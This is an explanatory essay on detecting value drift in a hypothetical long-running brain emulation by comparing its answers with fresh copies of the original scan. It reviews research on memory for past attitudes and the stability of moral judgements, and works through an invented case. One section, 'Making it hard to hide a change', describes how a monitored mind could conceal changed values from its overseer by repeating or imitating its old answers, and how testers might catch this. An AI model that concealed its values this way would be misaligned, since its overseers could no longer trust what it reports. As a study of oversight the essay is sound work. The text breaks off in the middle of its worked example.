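# Checking a long-running brain emulation against fresh copies of its original scan

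## The proposal and where it came from

A whole brain emulation, or emulation for short, is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and answer as that person would. Nobody has built one. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson gave an early, plain description of how it might work. Engineers would take a real brain apart, identify each unit, its internal state and its connections to other units, and then run models of all the units together on a computer. The models would only need to be accurate enough that the whole responds to a given input with the same sort of output as the original brain. Hanson called the result an "upload", as does much of the older literature.

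In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (2025), Schons uses "emulation" only for a model that recreates the internal architecture that produces behaviour, and "simulation" for one that matches only the behaviour. A language model trained on someone's letters is a simulation in this sense, even if it imitates that person very well.

An emulation is software, so its operator can copy it. Every copy starts from the original scan, the stored record of the person's brain, which does not change when the copies do. The operator may also be able to run the emulation faster than a biological brain works. It could then live through a year of subjective time, meaning time as the emulation experiences it, while a day passes outside.

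### Why run a person for centuries

Some questions seem to need more thought than one lifetime allows. The standard example comes from *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012). "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI system its goal by describing a process that would work out the goal, instead of stating the goal directly.

A blog post, *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), summarises the construction, which combines a mathematical model of a single human brain with a specified environment in which that brain spends centuries reflecting on the nature of the good. The AI's goal is whatever utility function (a rule that scores outcomes by how good they are) the brain arrives at. The post compares this to defining a number as "the count of primes below 2 to the power 2^100", which picks out one exact number even though nobody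 can count that far. Similarly, the construction defines a goal even if nobody ever runs the brain model, because an AI could try to reason about what the brain would conclude. Christiano did not think this adequately solved the problem of controlling AI, but offered it as the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences.

The scheme works only if the person at the end of those centuries still cares about what the person at the start cared about, or has changed for reasons the earlier person would respect. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) lists the usual causes of change in human values as ageing, social pressure, new information or arguments, and bodily conditions such as hunger. An operator could spare an emulation from hunger and perhaps from ageing. Social pressure is harder to remove, since a person left alone for centuries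 might well go mad and a person with companions will feel their influence. The emulation still has to encounter new information and arguments, because they are the purpose of the scheme.

Computers can store a mind without losing a single bit, but as Finnveden and colleagues point out, error correction does not prevent changes that arise when a program runs exactly as it should. Human values seem to consist of many heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought, mixed in with everything else a mind does. An emulation that learns for a thousand years rewrites much of that material, and some of its values may change as a result.

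Drift is a change in values that did not come from learning or reasoning the starting person would accept as a good reason to change. Learning is a change of answer that comes from new facts, skills, experience or sound argument. For example, a person has learned if they give up a view after finding that it rested on a false statistic, but has probably drifted if they give it up because every companion for two centuries found it ridiculous. The definition of drift is disputed, partly because the starting person may not know enough to recognise a good reason.

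Asking an emulation whether its values have drifted may not reveal a problem, because an emulation whose values had drifted would tend to approve of the result. This argument draws on a LessWrong discussion of uploading titled *A world of competing human emulations*. One participant remarked that people usually endorse the way their values change, so change need not be bad. Another replied that this endorsement is nearly a tautology, since people judge the change by the values they now hold. The second participant guessed that this explains about 70% of the endorsement, and that the habit of justifying one's decisions in retrospect explains another 20%.

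### The check in its simplest form

The operator starts a new emulation (the fresh copy) from the original scan, asks it a question that the long-running emulation (the veteran) has also answered, and compares the two answers. Neither emulation sees the other's answer beforehand. The fresh copy has no memory of anything the veteran has lived through since the scan, so its answer is a second opinion from someone who has not been changed by those experiences.

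A long-running emulation can be compared with its younger self by questioning a fresh copy of the original scan, which is impossible with an ordinary human being. The emulation and the copy began as the same brain, and the main difference between them is the time the emulation has lived since the scan. If their answers differ, something in that time may be the cause.

It may also have been nothing much. People waver, and a small change in the wording of a question or in what came before it can tip an answer. Two fresh copies that meet a question in slightly different circumstances will sometimes disagree, although neither has changed its values. The rate at which they do so is the ordinary inconsistency of the person, and the veteran has to differ from a fresh copy by more than that before the difference means anything. (Two copies that run on identical inputs with no randomness in the model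 would always agree. That would be a fact about the computer and would say nothing about how firmly the person holds the view.)

The veteran may also have discovered things that would change the fresh copy's answer at once. An operator can give the fresh copy a briefing, which is material that lets it answer with some of the veteran's knowledge. But a briefing risks contamination, which happens when it changes the fresh copy's values, or persuades it by something other than good reasons, so that the copy no longer serves as a baseline.

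The operator may also have kept checkpoints, which are saved states of the veteran from various points in its run, and can restart any of them. Checkpoints help show when a change happened. They also allow a rollback, in which the operator stops the veteran and continues from an earlier checkpoint.

Comparing the long-running emulation with a fresh copy measures change since the scan, so it cannot reveal a fault that was there from the start. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* gives an example when it asks whether the brain model should include hunger. Hungry people are less charitable, which is a reason to leave hunger out, but the capacity to be hungry may be part of what grounds human sympathy. If leaving it out distorts the person's ethics, both emulations will have the same distortion and may agree perfectly. The check would also miss a different kind of failure, in which the two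 agree because the long-running emulation's views hardened early and a thousand years of argument didn't change them.

### Preventing drift and detecting it

The earliest scheme behind this proposal tried to prevent drift. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considered groups of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Every copy made from one saved state begins with the same motives and loyalties. Before relying on that state, its owners could put copies of it through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations while directly monitoring the emulation software. Each working copy would work for a short period, consent to deletion, and be replaced by another copy of the same state before experience could change its values.

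The scheme involves a good deal of testing, but all of it concerns the saved state. Nobody compares an old copy with a new one, because no copy runs for long. The method therefore prevents drift but does not detect it. Shulman thought it could staff whole bureaucracies and police forces with officials whose values were identical and stable, and noted that such a force might protect a liberal constitution or uphold a permanent tyranny.

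A later variant shortened the interval to one subjective hour. It runs an upload of an ethical and brilliant scientist at very high speed and returns it to its starting state after each hour. The scientist may leave written notes for the next hour's self in a virtual library, but nothing else carries over. This too is meant to prevent drift, since an hour leaves little room for a change of character. The hour also limits what the scientist can do. Reading 15,000 words of notes at 250 words a minute would take the full hour and leave no time to think, so the library would soon hold more than the scientist could use. Some work can be divided into hour-long pieces, but a question that takes decades of accumulated understanding probably cannot. For such a question, the operator has to let the emulation run on, accept some risk of drift, and check for it.

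*AGI and Lock-in* discusses detecting drift as well as preventing it. Finnveden and colleagues ask whether an institution could stay faithful to a set of values for millions of years. They mainly have newly designed AI systems in mind, with human emulations as one possible case. The institution would store whole minds in many places, with error correction. When a novel or high-stakes decision came up, it would start one or more of these minds from scratch, tell them what they needed to know, and ask them to judge. This prevents drift rather than detecting it, because a freshly started mind has had no time to drift, except through the information it needs for the case.

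But some work needs a mind that has been learning for a long time. For this, Finnveden and colleagues propose that less-informed versions of a system should supervise the more-informed ones and keep retesting them. They count it as a warning sign if a system endorses options that less-informed versions of itself strongly reject. Their proposal is the nearest precedent for checking a long-running emulation against a fresh copy. They also describe how testers could examine a human being if they had unlimited digital copies of that person. The copies could have thousands of separate conversations, some stressful and some relaxed, each with a different partner, while the testers monitored the emulated brain's activity for signs of lying.

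If their institution fears change enough, it can refuse to investigate troubling ideas and can even halt progress in philosophy altogether. Someone who runs an emulation for centuries to learn something cannot do that without giving up the project. They must therefore be able to tell drift from an appropriate response to new information, and *AGI and Lock-in* offers three signs to look for.

### How far brain emulation has got

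All of this is a long way off. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and they leave aside whether an emulation would preserve a personality. According to Schons, whole-brain models existed by then for a worm, the larval zebrafish and the fruit fly, though none was fully accurate, and models of rodents covered only parts of the brain. Researchers had also tested a basic network of human size on about 14,000 graphics processors, and it ran 120 times slower than real time. At that pace a thousand subjective years would take 120,000 years. The Decoder reported in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* that the startup Eon Systems announced in March 2026 that it had connected a model of more than 125,000 fruit fly neurons to a virtual body, and that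 it hopes to emulate a mouse within two years. The connections in Eon's model do not change with experience, so the fly cannot form long-term memories, according to *Un experimento revolucionario* in the Mexican newspaper Cuarto Poder. In September a group from the Janelia research campus, Cambridge and Google published a wiring map of the male fly's entire central nervous system, which has 166,700 neurons. The map took ten years to make and required 44 person-years of proofreading by hand, according to 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了* (2026), a Chinese technology report. Within days, hobbyists had the fly flying around in video games. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined how these demonstrations worked and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". He wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that most of those with available source code do not show a full loop from sensation to movement.

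A sceptic argued in 2026 that emulations would do little for AI safety even if they arrived, because they will almost certainly come after AI systems that match human abilities and will cost far more than those systems for the same work. The sceptic estimated that each emulation would need about 20,000 high-end AI chips, at some $40,000 an hour, to run at perhaps five times human speed at best, and also doubted that a human being would stay trustworthy in such strange circumstances. The sceptic was writing about the first years of advanced AI and expressly set aside later uses such as long reflection on values, so the argument does not refute a proposal like Christiano's. Still, by these figures, running one emulation for a thousand subjective years at five times human speed would take 200 calendar years and cost about $70 billion.

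One of the sceptic's technical worries is that an emulation may use slightly wrong rules for changing its connections as it learns. Scientists understand these rules in the brain much less well than they understand how signals travel from neuron to neuron. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might seem normal on its first day but grow steadily less like the original person. A fresh copy would run on the same faulty rules, but for too short a time to show much of the effect. A difference between the veteran and a fresh copy could therefore come from an engineering fault that arguing with the veteran would not reveal.

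### The running example

Ana is a hypothetical person, and the numbers in her case are invented. She was 40 when she was scanned. Since then, an emulation of her has worked for 1,000 subjective years on the single question of what people alive now owe to future people.

The operator saved a checkpoint every ten subjective years from year 10 to year 1,000, for a total of 100. The original scan serves as year 0. The test set has 200 yes-or-no questions. One might be, "Is it wrong to use up a resource that nobody can replace, if doing so would end hunger for everyone now alive?" A yes-or-no answer leaves out most of what Ana thinks about the question, but it makes the answers easy to count.

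The veteran Ana has lived 1,040 years and shares only the first 40, about 4%, with any fresh copy. A fresh copy's memories end at the scan, so she has thought about future people only as much as Ana had by the age of 40, which may be very little. The operator asks both of them the 200 questions. Where their answers differ, the veteran may have learned something or drifted, or Ana may never have had a settled view.

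## What a fresh copy reveals that memory and records do not

An operator can start a fresh copy to find out what someone used to think, but the copy needs about as much computing power as the veteran for as long as the questioning lasts, and starting it creates a new person. It takes fewer resources to ask the veteran what she remembers believing at 40, or to look up what Ana said at that age, if anyone kept a record.

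### Asking the veteran

People are bad at remembering their own former opinions. In *Our Secret Attitude Changes*, the psychologist Jeremy Dean describes an experiment that Goethals and Reckman published in 1973. They asked high school students about several social issues, including whether busing children to school would help racial integration. A couple of weeks later they brought the students back to discuss busing, with supporters in one group and opponents in another. Each group also included someone working for the experimenters, who had come with persuasive arguments for the other side. Both groups changed their minds.

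The students then tried to recall their original answers. Those who had started out against busing remembered having been much more favourable than they had been, and those who had started out in favour remembered having been against it. They said the discussion had not affected their views much and, if anything, had confirmed what they already thought. A control group that had no discussion recalled its earlier answers correctly, so ordinary forgetting does not explain the result. Dean adds that the students had no idea anyone was trying to change their minds, and that people may remember long-held, emotional views more accurately.

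The same thing happens over years. *Can Voters Predict Changes in Their Own Attitudes?* (Lowenthal and Loewenstein, 2001) reviews several studies that interviewed the same people more than once. In one of them (Markus, 1986), parents and their children gave their positions on issues such as welfare spending and equality for women in 1973 and again in 1982, when they also tried to recall their 1973 positions. Their views had been fairly stable, but they still overestimated the stability. Their recollections were closer to what they believed in 1982 than to what they had said in 1973.

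Such a recollection may be poor evidence, judging by another study in the review, by Niemi, Katz and Newman (1980). About 78% of respondents in an American panel reported the same party allegiance in 1972 and 1976, and about 22% had changed. Of those who had not changed, 96% correctly said so, but 91% of those who had changed also said that they had not. In a group of 1,000 voters with these proportions, 949 would say they had not changed, and 200 of those (21%) would be wrong. An interviewer would have put the chance of a change at 22% before asking, so hearing "I haven't changed" is almost no evidence.

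Warning people about the problem does not seem to fix it. *From Primary to Presidency* followed American adults through the 2016 presidential election, surveying 602 people in May, 414 just before the vote and 329 the following January. Participants rated candidates from 0 to 100 and later tried to recall their earlier ratings. Those who had changed their opinion of a candidate remembered the old opinion as closer to the new one than it was. In the last survey, the researchers explained this bias and asked participants whether it might have affected them, but they were largely unaware that it had.

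Memory can also overstate change, so the operator cannot simply assume more change than the veteran reports. According to the psychologist Michael Ross, whose theory Lowenthal and Loewenstein summarise, people reconstruct an old opinion rather than retrieve it. They start from their present opinion and adjust it according to their beliefs about how people change. Most people think their attitudes are fairly constant, so they adjust too little, but someone who expects to have changed may adjust too much. Markus found that parents believed their views had changed more than their children's had, although there was no significant difference between the two groups. Conway and Ross (1984) put some students through a study-skills course and left others on a waiting list. Those who took the course later remembered their original skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, while those on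 the waiting list did not.

A person who has spent 1,000 years on one question would surely expect to have changed. The veteran Ana might therefore remember her younger self as more naive than she was, and credit her long study for a view she had held from the start. She might also underestimate how much she had changed on matters she never thought were in question. These errors run in opposite directions, so the operator cannot correct for both by adding a fixed amount to her estimate of the change.

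These studies also cover much shorter periods than an emulation's run. In one of the longest, Offer and colleagues interviewed 73 mentally healthy 14-year-old boys in 1962 and interviewed 67 of them again at the age of 48. Both interviews covered family relationships, home life, dating, sexuality, religion, parental discipline and general activities. The men's memories of what they had reported as boys were generally no more accurate than chance. Some of the boys may not have told the interviewer the truth about sex or religion, which is less likely to be a problem with Ana because she was an adult when she was scanned. But the veteran has to remember across 1,000 years rather than 34.

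It also doesn't help much if the veteran tells the same story each time. *Stability of childhood maltreatment self-reports* (2026) pooled studies that asked people about their childhoods more than once. In samples representative of the population, it found a correlation of 0.62 between repeated reports, where 1 would be perfect agreement. One explanation it offers for why adults' memories are stable is that people rehearse them and fit them into a coherent life story. A story can become stable in this way without being true. After telling friends for 600 years how she used to think, the veteran may mostly remember what she told them rather than how she thought.

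I would be a mistake to ignore her memory altogether, though.

The veteran's memory of its earlier views can still be compared with the fresh copy's answer. If the veteran says "I have always thought so" and the fresh copy disagrees, the veteran has changed without noticing, and the operator knows which views to look into first. The change may still have been for the better, since the arguments that changed the minds of Goethals and Reckman's students without their noticing could have been good ones.

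### Looking up what Ana said

A record made at the time of the scan avoids all of this and takes little time to make. If Ana spent three minutes on each of the 200 questions before her scan (an invented figure, like the others in her case), she needed ten hours. The answers stay the same for as long as someone stores them properly, nobody with a stake in a later dispute can influence them, and consulting them does not require starting a new mind. For the questions Ana did answer, the record also has one advantage over the fresh copy, because its answers come from Ana herself rather than from a model of her.

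But the record covers only the questions that somebody thought to ask. *AGI and Lock-in* illustrates this with the Bible, whose authors still influence the world through what they wrote, but who didn't write enough for anyone to determine what they would have thought about moral dilemmas created by new technologies. One could put such dilemmas to a stored human mind. Ana's operator is bound to run into the same difficulty with the record, since the long run is meant to reach questions that nobody had thought of. Suppose the veteran concludes that duties to future people are weaker if those people will be able to choose what makes them happy. Ana at 40 may never have considered the idea, and no list of questions drawn up that year would have included it.

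An old answer can also be hard to interpret. Suppose Ana said at 40 that it would be wrong to use up an irreplaceable resource to end hunger, and the veteran now says it would not. Ana may have been thinking of a rainforest, while the veteran is thinking of a metal. Or Ana may have doubted that the hunger would end. In either case, the two could care about the same things, and the operator could not tell from a yes-or-no record.

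The operator could and should have recorded Ana's reasons as well, but a useful follow-up question usually depends on the previous answer. Ten yes-or-no questions in a row allow 1,024 different sequences of answers, and an interview follows only one of them. Changes in wording also make answers harder to compare. *An analysis of retrospective and repeat prospective reports of adverse childhood experiences* found substantial differences between what young South Africans recalled of their childhoods and reports made during those childhoods, but lists among its limitations that the questions were not worded identically each time. Anyone who wants to use Ana's old answers has to ask the veteran the old questions word for word, even if they now seem badly framed.

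*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an institution could extend its records by storing a huge amount of data about its founders and using it to predict what they would have thought. The operator could do the same for Ana, but the accuracy of the predictions would be hard to check on questions far from anything she discussed. Ana could also forecast, before the scan, how her views would develop, so that the operator could set aside any change she expected. Lowenthal and Loewenstein's survey suggests that she would underestimate the change. They interviewed Pennsylvania voters in August 1996 and reached 163 of them again in October. Even over two months, the voters tended to underestimate how much their positions would change.

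### Asking a fresh copy

A fresh copy holds the views Ana held at 40, so she does not have to remember them. The operator can ask her a new question, ask what she took "resource" to mean, or change one detail of the case and see whether her answer changes. She may be wrong about why she holds a view, as people often are, but she can at least apply it to a case Ana never encountered.

The fresh copy's answer is still not quite what Ana would have said in her own kitchen the day before the scan. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, expect that becoming an emulation would itself change a person's personality, needs, desires and goals. They suggest testing the emulation directly after the upload, before it has had much time to change its view of itself. The fresh copy has just learned that she is software, while the veteran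 got used to it centuries ago, so a difference between them on, say, the value of bodily life might come from the fresh copy's shock.

The operator can guard against this by asking the veteran the test questions on her own first day. Her answers then give a second baseline from someone in the same position as the fresh copy. The two sets of answers should agree to within ordinary inconsistency. If they don't, the way the operator starts or questions the copies has probably changed, and the operator should resolve that before drawing conclusions about the veteran.

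### Faults that both copies share

The comparison misses any fault that was there from the start. Suppose a view can be placed on a numerical scale, and let *v* be Ana's view before the scan, *e* the error that the scan and the software introduce from the start, and *c* the change since then. The fresh copy's view is *v* + *e*, and the veteran's is *v* + *e* + *c*. Subtracting the first from the second leaves only *c*, however large *e* is.

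Suppose a scanning error reverses Ana's answers to 15 of the 200 questions. The veteran and the fresh copy both get all 15 wrong, so the operator counts 15 agreements. Starting more fresh copies does not help, since they all come from the same scan. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that error correction relies on assumptions about how independent errors are of one another. A majority vote among 100 copies can remove random slips but not a mistake that all 100 share.

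Real faults will not always fit this sum neatly. For example, the effect of the faulty learning rules described earlier would be part of *c* and would look like a change of mind. The table shows what an operator could expect from two comparisons.

| Situation | Veteran compared with fresh copy | Fresh copy compared with Ana's recorded answers |
|---|---|---|
| The veteran's views have changed since the scan | Difference | No difference |
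| The scan missed some connections | No difference | Possible difference |
| The software distorts every copy from the start | No difference | Possible difference |
| The rules for learning are slightly wrong | Difference that looks like a change of mind | Little or no difference |
| Ana already held a bad value at 40 | No difference | No difference |

The last column is a test of fidelity, which Linssen and Koene define as how closely the emulation corresponds to the real person. In one of their examples of possible errors, manual proofreading of a map of a fruit fly larva's brain suggested that the reconstruction had missed some connections between neurons. If connections store memories, similar omissions in a human scan could erase or distort them, as amnesia does. In another example, the software causes the error. A computer advances a model of the brain in small time steps, and if the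 steps are too large, neurons may fire in sync when the real ones would not.

Linssen and Koene propose a large battery of tests. Some measure how often neurons fire, how their activity is correlated and how the network responds to a stimulus. Others are standard psychological tests of memory, planning, attention, language and social understanding. Personal tests would require the emulation to retrieve specific memories or show skill in the person's own field. The emulation should perform as the person did rather than score highly, so if Ana was dyslexic, her emulation should be dyslexic too.

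Most of these tests need results from the biological Ana for comparison. If scanning destroys the brain, as it would in Hanson's early description, the operator has to collect those results beforehand. The battery should also include many questions about values, because an emulation could plan and remember exactly as Ana did and still care less about strangers than she did.

Testers can find some software faults without any record of the original person. Linssen and Koene note that it is easy to run versions of a model with different settings and compare them. The operator could start two fresh copies from Ana's scan, run one with time jumps half as long, and ask both the 200 questions. Halving the jumps typically doubles the computation, which is practical for a few hours of questioning even if it would not be for 1,000 years. If the copies disagree by more than ordinary inconsistency, the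 setting is affecting Ana's views. This test would miss a fault in the scan, because both copies start from the same scan.

Linssen and Koene call even a comprehensive battery of tests "necessary, but not sufficient" for judging fidelity. No test of fidelity can detect the fault in the table's last row. If Ana at 40 cared too little about people far away, a perfect emulation would too, and the testers would count that as a success. No comparison between copies can settle whether her starting values deserve any authority.

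## Choosing the questions and measuring ordinary inconsistency

Comparing the veteran with a fresh copy reveals only changes that affect the answers to the questions asked. Ana's operator has 200 yes-or-no questions, and a different 200 might have shown much more or much less disagreement. The operator also needs a figure for Ana's ordinary inconsistency.

### What to ask

The operator can ask about values directly, for example, "Do people who will live in 500 years matter as much as people alive today?" Direct questions are quick to write and can cover a wide range of values. But two people can both say yes and mean different things by "matter". Direct questions also make it obvious what the operator wants to know, so they are the easiest kind to answer insincerely.

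A concrete dilemma makes the person choose between things she values. Ana might say that future people matter as much as people alive today and still refuse to let ten people die now to save eleven people 500 years from now. Her answer will also depend on her factual beliefs, so the question should state how certain each outcome is and whether there are other options.

Rehren, in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that people's answers to dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others were about as stable as their answers to the statements on two standard questionnaires about morality. The operator can therefore use both kinds of question. Dilemmas set one value against another, so if the veteran endorses the same general statements as the fresh copy but decides the dilemmas differently, she may have kept her principles and changed how much weight she gives each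 one.

Both copies also have to answer in the same format, because the format can change the answer. *Moral preference reversals* reports experiments in which people compared killing a person directly to save many others with killing a person indirectly to save a few. People judged the direct killing better more often in a matching task, where they adjust a number until two options seem equally good, than when they chose between the acts or rated them.

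Staged choices test what someone does when she thinks the decision is real. In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) adapted the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit whoever is on the main track unless someone diverts it onto a side track. Dickinson replaced the people on the tracks with other participants' payments. The same people who made these choices also answered hypothetical trolley dilemmas, so a researcher can compare what they said with what they did. Ana's operator could ask each copy to divide a block of computing time between a project that helps people now and one that would help people in the far future.

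This takes a lot of work for a single answer, and after 1,000 years the veteran may well recognise a staged situation. The stakes may also differ between the copies, because the veteran might be taking computing time away from friends, while the fresh copy has not met anyone yet.

Open essays show a person's reasons. The writer decides which considerations to raise and can explain what she takes a word such as "resource" to mean. But nobody can count agreements between essays as they can between yes-or-no answers, and after a thousand years of practice the veteran will write very differently from the fresh copy even if they care about the same things. A sensible test would probably count answers to many dilemmas and use a few essays and staged choices to help interpret the count.

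### Making it hard to hide a change

The veteran may have a reason to hide a change in her values, especially if she expects the operator to stop her run because of it. The simplest way to hide it is to repeat her old answers. If the operator asked her the questions on her first day, as a second baseline, she will have seen them before.

People forget their survey answers fairly quickly. *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys* (Rettig and Struminskaya, 2023) cites an experiment in which about 70% of respondents correctly repeated their answers after nine minutes and about 40% after two weeks. Some of them could do this without remembering their answers because their opinions had not changed. To separate memory from stable opinion, researchers compare people who say they remember their answer with people who say they don't, and attribute the difference in accuracy to memory. Rettig and Struminskaya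 made this comparison with members of a German survey panel after four months and concluded that memory was by then unlikely to distort the results much.

A veteran who answered 200 questions centuries ago and has not thought about them since is therefore unlikely to remember her answers, but one who expected another test could have written them down.

New questions get around this, because a fresh copy can answer even a brand-new question. The operator can mix them with old questions of the same kind and difficulty. Suppose the veteran agreed with a fresh copy on 90 of 100 old questions but on only 65 of 100 new ones (invented figures). The operator should then count only the new questions, because her answers to the old ones would be poor evidence that her values had stayed the same, even if she only wanted to seem consistent and never meant to deceive anyone.

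The veteran could still try to answer as her younger self would have. She would probably do this badly where she has changed without noticing, since people tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were. But she would do it better for the changes she knows about, which are the ones she would want to hide. Follow-up questions make the imitation harder to keep up.

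The operator might also consider indirect tests, which are used to infer attitudes from things like response speed, but their results are less consistent than answers to direct questions. *Temporal Stability of Implicit and Explicit Measures* (Gawronski, Morrison and colleagues, 2017) found an average correlation of 0.54 between repeated indirect measurements, compared with 0.75 for direct ones. An indirect test would therefore have to show a larger difference between the copies before the operator could distinguish it from ordinary inconsistency.

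Graders should read the essays without knowing which copy wrote them, because someone who expects drift will tend to find it. The veteran will mention things that happened after the scan, which can identify it even with the names removed, so an assistant who does no grading can reduce each essay to a plain list of claims and reasons. The operator can then mix pairs by the veteran and a fresh copy with pairs by two fresh copies, and ask the graders whether the two writers in each pair have the same values. The pairs by two fresh copies show how often graders see a difference where there is none.

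Graders can also guess which essays came from the veteran and explain their guesses. If they mention style or events, the assistant has to edit the essays again, but if they mention values, they may have found the difference the test is meant to detect.

### Why two fresh copies disagree

Some of the disagreement between fresh copies may come from the emulation itself. Brain cells do not always respond the same way to the same input, so a faithful model may include some randomness. Two fresh copies that run on different random numbers would then begin to think slightly differently almost at once. This should not change Ana's answer to a question she finds easy, but it might decide her answer to a close call.

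The order and wording of questions can also affect the answers, even from people who have studied the questions for years. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. One scenario described a disease that would kill 800 people. Some participants chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-four chance of saving all 800. Others chose between the same options, described by how many people would die. People usually prefer the certain option when the wording is about lives saved, and the gamble when it is about deaths.

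The wording and the order of the scenarios affected the philosophers' answers as much as the other academics' answers. Half of the participants were told to reflect and to consider other ways of describing each case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. This did not reduce the effects. The effects were also no weaker among people who claimed expertise on the issues or said they already had a stable opinion. The veteran's answers may therefore still depend on wording and order, even after a thousand years of study.

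The operator should therefore give every copy its own random order and choose at random among several equivalent wordings of each question. If two fresh copies answered in one order and the veteran in another, the baseline may be wrong, because the effect of order would add to the veteran's disagreements with the fresh copies but not to those between the fresh copies. Using one fixed order would produce less random disagreement, but an order that makes a 40-year-old Ana more likely to say yes might not have the same effect on the veteran.

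### How often people contradict themselves

Psychologists have measured inconsistency in ordinary people by asking them the same moral questions twice. In *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, Helzer and colleagues (2017) gave 122 adults a set of dilemmas in two sessions at least eight days apart. People's average answers in the two sessions correlated at 0.66. In two further studies, with 130 and 327 adults, each person made 32 judgements in eight different contexts. Totals across many judgements by the same person were almost perfectly consistent.

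Totals are useful for describing Ana's general outlook, but they can hide changes. If the veteran switched 25 answers from yes to no and another 25 from no to yes, her total would stay the same. So the operator has to compare the answers one by one, and single answers are less stable than totals.

In *How Stable Are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong had 288 participants read six dilemmas in which killing one person would save five, and rate on a seven-point scale whether someone should do it. Participants rated the same dilemmas again six to eight days later, with the characters' names changed to make the cases seem less familiar. On average, 49% of ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint from "should" to "should not" or the other way. The share that crossed the midpoint ranged from 8% to 20% across the six dilemmas.

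These people did not seem to be changing their minds for good reasons. If they had been, most of the new answers should have lasted, but when 241 of them came back for a third session, those who had changed an answer once were more likely to change it again. About 16% said they had changed their mind about at least one dilemma after thinking or talking about it, and they accounted for only about a fifth of the moves across the midpoint.

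People are least consistent when a choice is close. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, which analysed 52 people, participants chose their favoured patient at least 99% of the time in three easy cases, but only 86% to 88% of the time in three hard ones. If someone picks the same patient 86% of the time, two of their answers to that case will differ with a probability of 24% (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). In the hard cases, participants took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice, so haste does not seem to have caused the inconsistency.

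A larger study of the same kind, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), followed 404 people through at least three sessions. Their answers to repeated cases changed 6% to 20% of the time. Some participants also changed how they decided, relying more and more on whichever feature of the patients they considered most important. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what they thought, and their answers alone are not enough to tell which. The veteran has had far more practice with dilemmas than any of these people, so a simpler way of deciding could explain some of her changes.

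These figures can't replace a measurement on Ana herself. The people in these studies lived through days or weeks between sessions, while two fresh copies can start from the same moment. Consistency also varies from person to person and from question to question. Some existing tests lack such a figure altogether. *To kill or not to kill*, a review of measures of moral decision-making, notes that one of them has no evidence on its stability over time.

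### When the scale changes

Ratings can change even when the person's view does not. Sprangers and Schwartz (1999), in *Integrating response shift into health-related quality of life research*, studied how patients adapt to a serious or chronic illness. A patient whose health has got worse may rate her quality of life as highly as before. Sprangers and Schwartz call a change in the meaning of a person's ratings a "response shift", and describe three sources of it. The patient's internal standards may have changed, so that a 7 now stands for what she would once have called a 5. She may have different priorities, such as caring more about her family and less about her work. Or she may have a different idea of what "quality of life" includes.

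For Ana's operator, a change of priorities is a change in values, which is what the test is meant to find. The other two can be false alarms. Suppose a fresh copy rates the importance of future people at 8 out of 10 and the veteran rates it at 6. The veteran may care less about them, or, after centuries of studying disasters that could end humanity, she may be saving the top of the scale for those.

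The operator can check whether the veteran uses the rating scale differently by asking both copies to rate a few fixed cases, such as a broken promise to a friend or the theft of a week's wages. If the veteran rates everything about two points lower than the fresh copy does, she is probably using the scale differently. The operator can also avoid the scale by asking about quantities, such as how many people the veteran would have to save 200 years from now to justify not saving 1,000 people today.

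Yes-or-no questions have a similar problem, because someone who starts to use "wrong" only for terrible acts will say "not wrong" more often. Nearly all the changed answers would then go from "wrong" to "not wrong". Asking which of two acts is worse avoids the need for a cut-off.

### Matching the conditions

The fresh copy's shock at waking up as software could affect her answers. The veteran's own first-day answers cannot correct for this on questions the operator wrote later. The operator can at least match simpler conditions, such as the room, the interviewer, the time allowed and how tired each copy is.

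A frightened person might prefer to do nothing, whatever her values are. This is hard to notice in ordinary dilemmas because, as *Perceived Stress and Society-Wide Moral Judgment* explains, they always involve an act that breaks a moral norm and does more good than harm. A person may refuse because she respects the norm or because she is reluctant to act at all.

One way to separate the effects of fear from a change in values is the CNI model, which *Effects of Sadness and Fear on Moral Judgments in Public Emergency Events* uses to study how emotions affect moral judgement. The model estimates a person's sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to norms, and general preference for inaction. To use it, testers need some dilemmas in which the norm requires action and some in which the harm outweighs the good. If the fresh copy differs from the veteran mainly in preferring inaction, the operator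 should suspect fear before concluding that the veteran's values have changed.

Another option is to give the fresh copy time to settle in, but her experiences during that time may change her. In a month she may make a friend, read a book that impresses her or adopt a theory about what she is. A month is only about one part in 12,000 of the veteran's run, but the first month could easily change a person more than most later ones.

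The operator can find out how long she needs by questioning some fresh copies on day 1, others on day 30 and others on day 90, with each copy answering only once so that practice does not affect the result. Suppose copies from day 30 and day 90 disagree no more often than two copies from day 30 do. Then a month is probably enough, and a longer wait would only add to the new history. (Each of these copies is also a new person, to whom the operator has duties.)

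### Estimating how many answers changed

In Ana's case, two fresh copies disagree on 20 of the 200 questions, or 10%. The veteran and a fresh copy disagree on 60, or 30%. These numbers are invented, like the others in the example. The operator wants to know how many of Ana's settled answers have changed. A settled answer is the one she would give most often if she were asked the same question many times.

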